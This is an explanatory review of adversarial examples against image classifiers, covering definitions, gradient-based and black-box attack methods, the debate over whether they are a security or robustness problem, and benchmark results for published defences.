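# Adversarial Examples: Security Vulnerability or Robustness Limitation, and the Attack Surface of Vision Systems

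## What is an adversarial example, and what do robustness and security mean?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has designed to make a machine-learning model err. The model is often an image classifier, a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label. It does this using numerical parameters that its developers have fitted to many labelled pictures. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the pixels of a panda photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. A person can't see the difference, but the classifier, a network called GoogLeNet, labelled the altered panda a gibbon with high confidence.

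Vision models now process images from the cameras that unlock phones, read number plates and detect road signs for cars. People who study these models' errors disagree about what kind of problem an adversarial example is. Some treat it as an attack on a security vulnerability, comparable to the software flaws that vendors patch. Others see it as a sign of limited robustness, meaning that the model has learned its task less well than its test scores suggest. Much of the disagreement is about definitions.

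### Two definitions

The broader of two usages defines an adversarial example by the attacker's intention. An adversary must have supplied the input, but it need not resemble any other picture. This definition comes from OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), a post by Ian Goodfellow and five co-authors, and Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopted it in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get the video past an automatic copyright filter. The pirate may crop the frame or film a television screen, and viewers notice these alterations but tolerate them.

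The narrower usage requires an input that the model handles correctly and a small change to it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" for inputs changed in this way, and Goodfellow still used it that way in 2014. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) does too. The term "small-perturbation example" distinguishes this sense from the broad one. A perturbation is a change that someone makes to an input. The cropped boxing match is an adversarial example in the broad sense but not a small-perturbation example. The altered panda is both, if a researcher who computes such a picture to test a model counts as the attacker.

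Neither sense is specific to machine learning. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker may also fool a hand-coded classifier, and that camouflage fools people.

The double usage has a history that begins with security researchers. Biggio and Roli, in *Wild Patterns*, trace the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get an email past a spam filter and leave the message readable. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues asked more generally whether machine learning suits settings with an adversary, and sorted the possible attacks into types. Others worked on attacks against malware detectors. Deep learning researchers came to the subject through work by Szegedy and colleagues on how neural networks represent what they learn. Their 2013 paper gives no security motive. They described the errors they found as "blind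 spots" and puzzled over how a network that does so well on new pictures could have them. Thousands of papers followed, and many did cite security as their reason. Biggio and Roli complain that much of this work dates the field from 2014 and rediscovers what earlier researchers knew.

### The worst small change

To compute a small-perturbation example, an attacker sets up an optimisation problem. Write *x* for the image (a list of pixel values), *y* for its correct label and *θ* for the model's parameters. The loss *L*(*θ*, *x*, *y*) is a number that rises as the model's output moves away from the correct label. Developers train a model by adjusting *θ* to lower the loss. The attacker leaves *θ* alone and adds a perturbation *δ* to the image so as to raise it:

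$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

In this formula, the attacker seeks the perturbation *δ* that makes the model most wrong without changing any pixel by more than epsilon (*ε*). The term ‖*δ*‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. Some researchers instead limit the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, which allows large changes to a few pixels if the rest stay nearly the same.

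Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made this formula standard in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* and put the same maximisation inside training. In this procedure, called adversarial training, the developer looks for the parameters that minimise the average worst-case loss. Szegedy and colleagues had posed the attacker's problem in reverse, choosing a wrong label and searching for the smallest perturbation that would produce it.

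Finding exact solutions is infeasible for large networks, so attackers approximate them. The gradient of the loss shows whether making each pixel lighter or darker would increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, changes every pixel by *ε* in the direction that increases the loss, in a single step. Projected gradient descent, which Mądry and colleagues favour, takes many smaller steps and, after each one, moves any pixel that has changed by more than *ε* back to that limit.

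### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the products to get a score, and compares the score with a threshold. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, each with a value from 0 to 1. Each weight is either 0.01 or -0.01, and the image's score is 0.8 above the threshold for "panda".

An attacker now changes every pixel by 0.01, darkening those with positive weights and lightening those with negative weights. (Assume that no pixel is too close to pure black or white to change by this much.) Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so ten thousand of them lower it by 1.0. The score ends up 0.2 below the threshold and the label flips, although no pixel has changed by more than about two and a half of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image.

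If a coin toss decides the direction of each pixel's change instead, every pixel still shifts the score by 0.0001, but about half of the shifts go up and half go down, so they nearly cancel. The typical total is 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.01, one eightieth of what it would take to flip the label. With weights of the same size, the worst-case shift grows in proportion to the number of pixels and the typical random shift only with its square root, so the gap between a deliberate attack and random noise is wider for larger images.

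Szegedy and colleagues had seen this gap in an experiment on handwritten digits. A classifier was still right 51% of the time when random noise made the digits hardly readable. Perturbations about one sixteenth as large, computed against that model, reduced its accuracy to zero.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized that they behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply. Their one-step method assumes this. With *ε* = 0.25, a perturbation that people can see but that leaves the digits legible, one deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. This result is evidence for the hypothesis and makes linearity a plausible cause, but it does not rule out others.

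### Robust accuracy

Ordinary accuracy is the share of test images that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy counts an image only if the label stays correct under every allowed perturbation:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\, f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{ for all } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \,\big]$$

Here *f* is the classifier, *N* is the number of test images, and the term with the bold 1 equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise.

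Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), who run a public leaderboard of robust models, write in *RobustBench* that checking every perturbation is intractable in general. Researchers instead run an attack and publish the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after the worst perturbation the attack can find. If the attack finds a perturbation that changes the label, the model has certainly failed on that image, but if it finds none, a better attack might. The published share is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and a weak attack overstates the model's robustness.

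A robust accuracy figure means very little without the epsilon and the attack used to measure it. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a set of four attacks run in sequence, each only on the images the model still labels correctly after the earlier attacks. A model from March 2021 at the top of the leaderboard correctly labelled 92.23% of unaltered images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy was 66.58% under AutoAttack with *ε* = 8/255, and 66.56% when one more attack was added. For ImageNet, a larger collection, the usual limit is *ε* = 4/255.

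Researchers still use the measure routinely. *VanillaBench* (2026) takes 98 robust models from the same leaderboard for the CIFAR-10 setting alone. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) described robustness to bounded perturbations as a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved.

### What the attacker knows

The gradient methods require the model's parameters, so they are white-box attacks, which use knowledge of the model's internals. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the white-box attacker as someone with full knowledge of the system, including its training data. Few real attackers know that much, but researchers assume it to test a system against the worst adversary it could face.

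In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the system's internals but can often submit inputs and see the results. If the system returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to an input and measuring how the scores change. If it returns only a label, the attacker can search along the boundary where the label changes. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. They use "grey-box" for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a network's design but not its parameters. Biggio and Roli caution against taking "black-box" literally, because anyone who attacks an image classifier knows that it takes pixels as input and can guess what kinds of pictures its developers trained it on.

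An attacker can also build a substitute, a separate model that performs the same task and is perhaps trained on labels returned by the target. The attacker runs a white-box attack on the substitute and submits the resulting images to the target. An attack transfers if it is built on one model and succeeds against another. OpenAI used transfer to explain why hiding the gradient is a poor defence. The model still gets the same images wrong, and a substitute helps the attacker find them.

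Adversarial examples made for one network can also fool another, but not reliably. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 images of digits into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. They then altered images so that the first network misclassified all of them. The second network misclassified only 5.9% of these images, compared with 2.4% of images with random noise of about the same size. When they made the perturbations roughly half as large again, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for equally large random noise. An attacker who develops adversarial examples on a substitute network may therefore have to accept more visible changes or more failures.

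### Robustness and security

Robustness is how well a system keeps performing correctly when its inputs or conditions change, whether the cause is an attacker or something unintended, such as fog or a dirty lens. In addition to its attack-based rankings, RobustBench scores models on common image corruptions. For these scores, Croce and colleagues average accuracy over many types and severities of corruption, because no attacker is choosing the worst one.

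Robust accuracy relates to both security and robustness. It measures performance in the worst case, which an attacker would look for, but its definition includes no person, motive or harm. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives separate reasons for measuring it: to defend against an adversary who will attack the system, and to find out how learning algorithms behave in the worst case. The terms also overlap, since Vassilev and colleagues use "robustness" for a system's ability to withstand attacks.

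Security also involves a policy and an attacker. A security policy is the set of stated or implied rules on what a system must prevent and who may do what with it. For example, the owner of a phone with face login relies on the rule that strangers cannot open it, whether or not the manufacturer wrote that rule down. Analysts describe the attacker in a threat model, which covers who the attacker is and what they want, know and can do.

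Biggio and Roli sort attackers' aims into evading detection, disrupting the service for legitimate users and extracting private information. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish attackers who need one specific wrong label from those who accept any error. What an attacker can do depends partly on the attack surface, which is all the places where someone can send data into a system or get data out of it. The formula with *ε* assumes one particular case, in which the attacker receives an image and may alter every pixel very slightly. The boxing pirate, by contrast, can make any alteration as long as people can still enjoy the match.

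CERT/CC, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which handles reports of software flaws, also defines a vulnerability in terms of policy. Its definition is "a set of conditions or behaviors" through which someone can violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". By this definition, whether a classifier's error on an altered picture is a vulnerability depends on the product that uses the classifier. The error is a vulnerability in a filter that has to keep certain images off a website, because the wrong label lets a forbidden image through, but not in an album that sorts holiday photographs, where the same wrong label breaks no rule that anyone depends on.

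According to CERT/CC, design decisions and changes in the environment can cause vulnerabilities, as can software defects, so a model can be vulnerable even if its code has no mistakes. Because the security policy may be implicit, two people can agree on every technical fact about a failure and still disagree about whether a vulnerability exists.

Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, apply this definition to machine learning and distinguish a vulnerability in a particular product from a weakness, a type of flaw that can occur in many products. Public registers list the two separately. Mislabelling slightly altered images would be a weakness. If a particular version of a face-login product lets in a stranger wearing printed glasses, that version would have a vulnerability.

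## Why do some researchers call adversarial examples a robustness problem?

In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues reviewed the papers that propose defences against small-perturbation examples on security grounds, and asked which real attackers the defences would stop. They found hardly any such attackers and suggested that researchers present this work as a contribution to machine learning rather than security. They wrote that errors an adversary finds by solving an optimisation problem "are still just errors" and are worth removing if possible.

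In well over fifty of the papers that Gilmer and colleagues surveyed, the attacker receives a random image and may change it only within the limit *ε*. They compared these rules with what real attackers can do.

### What attackers are free to submit

They sorted attackers by whether the attacker chooses the starting picture and by what the finished input still has to look like or achieve. This gives five sets of options.

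| What the attacker may submit | Scenario |
|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation: a given input, with changes that nobody can detect | They found none |
| Content-preserving perturbation: a given input, with visible changes as long as the content survives | A harasser posts a compromising picture of a particular person and has to get it past a social network's filter |
| Non-suspicious input: anything that a person would take for a real input | People on a banned list walk past cameras and guards in disguise |
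| Content-constrained input: anything that carries a certain payload | A spammer draws an advertisement from scratch as an image |
| Unconstrained input: anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that has face login |

For the first row, they looked for a product, service or system whose attacker must make an undetectable change, and found no convincing example. Attackers do often gain from subtlety, because they can deny what they did or use the same trick for longer. But if the subtle version fails, they can make a more visible change or start from another picture, and a defence that stops only the subtle version prevents neither.

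The limit *ε* is also a poor measure of how noticeable a change is. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hardly noticeable, but it changes many pixel values by a large amount and so exceeds the limit. Two altered images can also be the same distance from the original even though one looks nearly identical to it and the other is plainly damaged.

Gilmer and colleagues then examined the examples that defence papers cite. One is a pair of printed glasses that makes a face recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else. They argue that an attacker at a checkpoint with a guard would prefer a good prosthetic disguise, because it also fools the guard. For number plates, they suggest a clear spray that overexposes the photograph.

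### The knocked-over stop sign

The example these researchers encountered most often is a stop sign that an attacker alters slightly so that self-driving cars misread it. The attacker could also put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it over. A subtle alteration takes expertise and may fail on the model in the car, whereas knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works against every model, in any light and from any angle.

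Wind also knocks signs over, some junctions lack a sign they should have, and detectors miss some ordinary signs. The designers of a self-driving car therefore have to make it safe even when it detects no stop sign, whatever the reason. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that it is worth making a classifier less accurate on ordinary signs so that it can resist imperceptible changes.

The extra effort makes the subtle attack an unlikely choice, but a successful one could still do harm, and a sign that looks normal may stay in place longer than one lying on the pavement. The argument also doesn't settle whether altered signs fool a complete car, which other researchers have tested.

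### The test set attack

In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary, unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. If the model mislabels a share *p* of ordinary images, the attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average, and the chance of at least one error in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Many defences make *p* larger. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) uses an ordinary network as its example of a non-robust model. That network labels 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly and has a robust accuracy of zero. The robust model that led the RobustBench leaderboard in March 2021 labelled 92.23% correctly. An attacker who submits random test images therefore waits on average about 19 attempts for an error from the ordinary network and about 13 for one from the robust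 model. The defence has made the system easier for this attacker to beat, raising the chance of success within ten attempts from 41% to 55%.

The attack works only if any error serves the attacker's purpose, so it doesn't suit a thief who needs a phone to accept one particular face. The attacker also needs repeated attempts, which a social network may prevent by banning an account after the first forbidden picture. In the paper, Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors about how much weight ordinary test error deserves in security.

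Some people attack this way for fun. "Not Hotdog" is a phone app that detects whether a photograph contains a hot dog, and its users posted pictures on Twitter that it got wrong. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce several, including pictures of a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. Most of these users presumably had no training in machine learning.

Small-perturbation examples may be ordinary test errors that someone has searched for. In earlier work on an artificial dataset with many dimensions, Gilmer and other colleagues had proved that even a small test error means most inputs lie near a misclassified one. An adversary could reliably find errors even when the model failed on fewer than one random input in a hundred million. The networks they trained on this dataset were already about as robust as their test error allowed, so making them much more robust required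 reducing that error. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had shown an equally tight link between test error and robustness for photographs.

### Two experiments on handwritten digits

Gilmer and colleagues also tested the leading defence of the time, an adversarially trained network from Mądry's group that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The network was built to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Many researchers had tried to break it within that limit, and none had succeeded.

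In the first experiment, they dropped the limit and required only that the digit stay clearly readable. The attack could freely change any background pixel more than two steps from a bright pen stroke, and the network's accuracy fell to 0%. In the second, they drew a line across the digit at a random angle and repeated this with new lines until the network made an error. This took a median of 6 queries and required no access to the network's parameters, design or training data.

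These 2018 results cover one network and one small collection of images, and they don't show how later defences would perform. Gilmer and colleagues expected the outcome, since the developers had trained the network for a different limit. The experiments do show that an operator whose attackers may scribble on the picture can learn little from a high score within *ε*. Gilmer and colleagues propose a better test, in which researchers assemble families of alterations that preserve content, keep some families out of training, and measure accuracy on those.

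They argue only that defences against small-perturbation examples lack a security motive, though people sometimes take the argument to cover more. Four of the five rows in the table describe security problems, and spammers and pirates were active long before 2018. The paper treats adversarial examples, in the broad sense of the term, as a security matter throughout.

### Worn sensors and crooked cameras

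Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) reach a similar view in *Adversarial Examples*. They point out that a classifier cannot tell a small perturbation from a large one, and that in most cases no person is watching its inputs. An attacker therefore gains nothing by keeping the change small, so small and large perturbations are equivalent for security. Small changes matter for robustness, because a model's output should not jump when a sensor wears or sales in one region drift a little. The paper compares such a model to a car designed for temperatures up to 40 degrees, which should still run reasonably well at 41.

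Sensor wear, however, is not chosen to fool the model, and random changes shift a model's score far less than deliberate ones of the same size. A model can therefore fail against the worst perturbation within *ε* and be barely affected by ordinary wear of that size. But if no perturbation within *ε* changes the label, wear within *ε* cannot change it either.

Serban and colleagues also distinguish safety from both ideas, treating it as a property of a whole system. If a bank employee checks every decision of a model that approves loans, the system can be safe to operate even if the model is sensitive to adversarial examples.

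*A Brief Introduction to Adversarial Examples*, a post on Gradient Science, the blog of Mądry's research group, calls adversarial examples an issue of robustness "first and foremost". On this view, a classifier has to be accurate, and stay accurate when its inputs shift, before anyone can usefully discuss its security. Until then, it doesn't matter whether tampering or natural fluctuation causes the shift. The group had found that someone can also fool leading classifiers by picking the worst of the small rotations and sideways shifts that a crooked camera might produce.

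The post does list security as a real concern in fields where classifiers already do well on ordinary inputs. Companies now rely on that accuracy to sell face login and number-plate readers, so by the post's reasoning, security is now a real concern for those products.

### Patterns that people do not use

Another argument for calling adversarial examples a robustness problem comes from theories of why they exist. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced them to "non-robust features", which are patterns in the training images that help predict the label but that mean nothing to people and that a small perturbation can reverse.

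In their central experiment, they slightly altered each training picture until a trained network gave it a randomly chosen wrong label, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog. They then trained a new network on the altered pictures with these wrong labels. To a person, nearly every label in this set is wrong, yet the new network classified unaltered pictures with useful accuracy. Since the visible content matched the labels no better than chance, the network must have learned from the perturbations, so these contained patterns that go with cats in real photographs. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and got the same result.

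In a published exchange in 2019, critics accepted the explanation but considered it one case of a more general rule that models rely on superficial correlations and fail when these change for any reason. One of their examples used a filter that leaves only the finest detail, so that a photograph looks plain grey to a person. Models trained on such pictures still labelled half of the filtered ImageNet test set correctly. In another example, adversarial training made a model more robust to some kinds of noise but cut its accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%. The critics wanted "robustness" to cover natural corruption such as fog, and described robustness within *ε* as mostly unrelated to both security and real conditions.

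Ilyas and colleagues agreed that changes within *ε* are a very small part of what a model should withstand. They added that most researchers had treated sensitivity to noise as a defect that better models would lose, but in their account it can come from patterns that help the model. The fog figures show that robust accuracy can rise while a model gets worse in bad weather, so an engineer who hears that adversarial examples are a robustness problem still has to ask which kind of robustness to measure.

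Ilyas and colleagues' theory does not cover every case either. Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether an image that fooled the original also changed the copies' output. If it did, they concluded that the perturbation used patterns in the data. Otherwise, they called the image an "adversarial bug", a blind spot of that one trained network. Weak attacks often found bugs, while stronger ones mostly used patterns in the data. The bugs were also fragile. After Crawford and colleagues cropped, flipped, slightly rotated or recoloured images built to fool only the original network, the network labelled about 86% of them correctly. About 95% of images from an ordinary attack kept their wrong label after the same changes.

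### Shared directions and oversized classes

Two explanations from 2025 and 2026 concern how a network represents pictures internally, and the first is superposition. A network represents a picture as a list of numbers, and it can store more features than the list has entries if the features share directions in the space those numbers define. Features that share directions interfere with each other, but ordinary pictures activate few features at once, so the interference stays small and the network can learn to ignore it.

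An attacker can make small overlaps between features add up. Suppose 50 unrelated features each overlap with the "gibbon" direction by 0.1, and a perturbation activates each of them by 0.1. Each feature then adds 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to the network's reading for "gibbon", and together they add 0.5. Small changes to pixels add up the same way in the linear classifier, but here the accumulation happens across the network's internal features.

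Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on very small networks that had to represent 100 features with 20 internal units. When they made the features rarer, the networks used more superposition and generally became easier to fool. When they trained the networks adversarially, superposition fell. No one knows how to set the amount of superposition in ResNet18, a real image classifier, so they measured it indirectly by testing how accurately a second network could reconstruct the classifier's internal values from a few features at a time. The reconstructions were more accurate for the more robust versions of ResNet18, which suggests that these versions have less superposition. Gorton and Lewis conclude that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples, but say they cannot tell how much it contributes.

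*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) found that such interference is a sufficient but not necessary cause of adversarial vulnerability. In synthetic tests, attacks on one model worked more often on another when the two arranged their features more similarly, with the success rate rising from 5% to 98%.

Salvatore and colleagues estimate how many dimensions, or independent directions, there are in the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and an ordinary network's "cat" set has about 3,060 dimensions. By the same measure, real photographs of cats have only about 10. Because the network's "cat" set extends in nearly every direction, almost any picture of a dog is close to an image that the network confidently classifies as a cat.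 They call the gap between the two dimensions "exponential misalignment", because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

Across 18 networks, the sets shrank as robust accuracy rose, but those of the most robust networks still had about 250 dimensions. Random samples from most of the sets look like noise to a person, although a few from the smallest sets of the most robust networks are recognisable as a horse or a dog. The trend is a correlation, and the explanation of why larger sets make a network easier to fool rests on a simplified geometric model.

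Researchers have not agreed on one cause of adversarial examples. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) describes experiments on sets of images that differ only in resolution. For one set, the average squared change needed for an attack was about fifteen times smaller at the highest resolution than at the lowest. The paper leaves open whether this difference comes from high-dimensional geometry itself, from the structure of real data or from the way neural networks classify.

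### Does an internal cause settle the label?

In all these theories, the cause is what the model has learned or the space it works in. This does not imply that adversarial examples are a robustness problem in which attackers are incidental, and a comparison with ordinary software shows why.

A buffer overflow happens when a program sets aside memory for, for example, 16 characters and then copies in whatever the user typed without checking its length. If the user types 200, the rest overwrites neighbouring memory. That memory may hold the address of the instruction the program will run next, so an attacker who chooses the extra characters carefully can take control of the computer. The cause is a missing length check in the program, which would be there even if no attacker existed, and a user who enters a long name might crash the program by accident. Security engineers still treat a buffer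 overflow as a textbook vulnerability when an outsider can use it to do what the rules forbid.

The same holds for a classifier under the CERT/CC definition. Even if superposition fully explained why a filter lets a forbidden picture through, the filter would still have a vulnerability.

The cause matters for repair. A programmer can fix a buffer overflow by adding the missing length check, and the program loses nothing useful. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) cites transfer between different networks as a sign that the problem is systematic rather than an isolated implementation fault, so a vendor has no single line to correct. If superposition is the main cause, Gorton and Lewis expect an unavoidable trade-off, because a network without it can represent less. The adversarial bugs that Crawford and colleagues describe are most like an overflow, since each is specific to one trained network.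 Retraining the model from a new starting point would probably remove a given bug but might well introduce others.

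## What changes when an attacker chooses the input?

In a 2018 paper, Gilmer and colleagues question the security motive for small-perturbation defences. They reason that a classifier should be easier to attack if it errs in a larger volume of the input space, so a defence that raises ordinary test error makes a system less secure. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagrees in one subsection, arguing that the volume of errors is usually irrelevant. He judges errors in ordinary use by how often people run into them. For security, he asks whether errors are easy to find, whether an attacker can repeat them and whether many models share them.

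### Errors that an attacker can find, repeat and share

Developers usually assume that their training and test pictures are independent draws from the same source. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a lecture to a security workshop, explains how attackers break this assumption. They can pick pictures unlike any in the training set, as Goodfellow did with a photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material". They can also send the same picture repeatedly. If a model has a 99% test score, an attacker who finds one ordinary picture it gets wrong can submit that picture a thousand times and get a thousand errors.

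His example of errors that are rare but easy to find uses the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that moves every pixel value up or down by exactly *ε*. An image with *n* pixel values is a point in *n*-dimensional space, and the images within *ε* of it fill a small box around that point. The attack always moves the image to a corner of the box. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the box has 2³⁰⁷² corners. Corners have zero volume, so someone sampling the box at random would never expect to hit one. The attack computes which corner to use in one step, and most undefended models make an error there with very high probability.

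Strictly, the set of points the attack searches has zero volume, but the full set of errors may not, since other errors may surround the corner. The example still shows that an attacker's success rate can be close to 100% where random sampling would find almost no errors. This doesn't make small perturbations special, though, because an attacker can also reuse an ordinary test error, and may find one with little effort by guessing.

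In the digit experiment by Szegedy and colleagues, small perturbations often failed to fool a second network. An attacker can improve the odds by computing one image that fools several substitute networks at once. Liu and colleagues tested this with five networks, attacking each in turn with images computed on the other four. The targets labelled between 0% and 6% of the images correctly, according to the results reproduced in Goodfellow's lecture. The perturbations were large, with a root-mean-square change of about 17 of the 255 brightness steps.

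### How common must attacks be?

Most defences reduce accuracy on ordinary images, so whether one is worth using depends on how often attacks occur. Goodfellow thinks it is too optimistic in most cases to assume that an attacker is never present, and too pessimistic to assume that one always is.

The following numbers are invented. Model A labels 95% of ordinary images correctly and 0% of attack images. Model B labels 88% and 45% correctly. If a share *q* of all inputs are attacks, B makes fewer errors overall when

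$$0.88(1-q) + 0.45q > 0.95(1-q)$$

This simplifies to *q* > 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.45), or about 13.5%. In general, the break-even share is the accuracy a defence loses on ordinary images, divided by the sum of that loss and the accuracy it gains on attack images.

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a chart from *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) that applies this calculation to a real defence. Logit pairing extends adversarial training by penalising a network when its raw output scores for an image differ from its scores for the attacked version. On ImageNet, with *ε* = 16/255, the paper reports 27.9% accuracy under white-box attack, compared with 0.7% for a network with regular training. According to the chart, the defended model is the better choice if attacks make up at least 7.1% of inputs. By the formula above, a gain of 27.2 points and a threshold of 7.1% imply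 a loss of only about two points on ordinary images, which is why the threshold is lower than in the invented case. The chart also includes a version of plain adversarial training, which is not the best choice at any share of attacks.

### Attackers come where an attack pays

In his sum, Goodfellow assumes that all errors are equally bad and that *q* is the same for every model. He notes in the lecture that attackers may target the more vulnerable models more often.

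Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each attempt costs the attacker $6 and a success pays $10. Every attempt on model A succeeds, for a profit of $4. Attempts on model B succeed 55% of the time, so each one brings in $5.50 on average and loses 50 cents. A rational attacker therefore leaves B alone, and B gets 88% of its inputs right because they are all ordinary images. B is then more accurate than A once attacks exceed about 7.4% of A's inputs, instead of 13.5%.

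If a success pays $1,000, the attacker targets both models. Assuming that each new attempt has the same 55% chance of success, beating B takes 1.8 attempts on average, so the defence raises the cost of a success from $6 to about $11. The same robust accuracy can therefore deter a petty fraudster but make almost no difference to an attacker seeking a large payoff. An operator also can't estimate *q* from past traffic, because installing a different model may change it.

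### Defences that later attacks broke

The calculation also needs a reliable figure for accuracy under attack. Kannan and colleagues got their 27.9% with attacks of at most ten steps. Goodfellow warned in June 2018 that a smarter attack could lower such figures. A month later, in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran projected gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps on a network released by the defence's developers. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network gave 98.6% of the images the specific wrong label that the attack targeted. The defence had made the loss bumpier around some images, so the attack needed more steps to find errors that were still there.

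Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released. If those models were equally weak, the 7.1% threshold is far too low. The defence would then gain at most 0.6 points on attacked inputs and lose about two on the rest, so it would give a net benefit only if more than three quarters of all inputs were attacks.

The outcome depends largely on whether the attacker or the defender commits to a method first. If attackers commit first, the defender can collect examples, train on them and usually win. Goodfellow's example is the text CAPTCHA, the distorted lettering that websites use to keep out bots, which machine-learning systems have been able to read since 2013. If the defender commits first, an attacker can study the defence and design an attack for it. Such an attacker is called adaptive, and Goodfellow considers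 this order the main reason the problem remains unsolved.

In a talk at the same workshop, *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, Evans (2018) compares adaptive attackers with oblivious ones, who know the model but not the detector that protects it. The detector, from Evans's group, runs each picture of a handwritten digit through the network three times: unaltered, reduced to pure black and white, and smoothed. It rejects the picture if the output for either altered version differs too much from the output for the original. It caught 98.2% of an oblivious attacker's images, with false alarms on fewer than 4% of legitimate ones. An adaptive attacker searches for images that fool the network and also keep the outputs for both altered versions close to the output for the original. Such attacks succeeded up to 68% of the time when the perturbation could be any size, but at most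 6% of the time when it had to stay within a typical limit.

Many other defences did worse. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that later papers showed to be less robust than first reported. An early case was defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's confidence scores. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that the existing attack had failed against it only for superficial reasons and worked after small modifications. They advise anyone whose defence stops an attack to find out why.

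One warning sign is a defence that scores better against a stronger attacker, for example, better against white-box attacks than black-box ones. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so this result means the white-box attack failed to find adversarial examples that exist, and a better one would probably succeed.

Adversarial training is the main exception to this record. Kannan and colleagues built on it because a team that had broken several other defences failed to break this one.

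### The best current scores

The RobustBench leaderboard lists both a standard AutoAttack score and the lowest accuracy known from any attack. In 2026 its best entry for CIFAR-10, a network published in 2024, has a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255 and succeeds if the network gives any wrong label. The network labels 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. Its developers used 300 million synthetic images to train it. The adversarially trained network that Mądry's group published at a 2018 conference scores 44.04%, so there has been real progress. But CIFAR-10 is an easy task, and on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, the best robust accuracy is 42.66%.

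The list also shows that adaptive attacks can lower a model's robust accuracy. MeanSparse reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first, but an attack adapted to its extra component lowers this to 73.10%. Another model drops from 71.28% to 64.20% when the attacker reuses adversarial images made against the network it was built from. Four of the 98 published defences on the list have a robust accuracy below 1.5%, and two of those appeared at major conferences.

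These figures make the break-even calculation less artificial. The 2018 model is more accurate overall than the leaderboard's ordinary network (94.78% on unaltered images, zero under attack) if attacks exceed about 15% of inputs. For the 2024 model, the threshold is only 1.5%. But *VanillaBench* reports that the best conventional CIFAR-10 model reaches 99.5%. If an operator would otherwise use that model, and it also scores zero under attack, the threshold for the 2024 network rises almost fivefold, to about 7%.

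Attacks fool even the leading network on about 20 of every 100 test images, in addition to the six or so it gets wrong without any attack. An average over random images understates the risk from attackers who can choose which images to attack. Evans reports that one black-box attack on CIFAR-10 needed about 60,000 queries per image on average, but about 16,000 for the 20 easiest images. A different attack, with access to the model's internals, took 82 steps on average and 3.6 for the 20 easiest. Attackers don't need to know in advance which images are easy. In the white-box test, a simple rule for choosing which image to work on next found 20 successes in 1.22 times the minimum number of steps, while random choice took 20 times the minimum.

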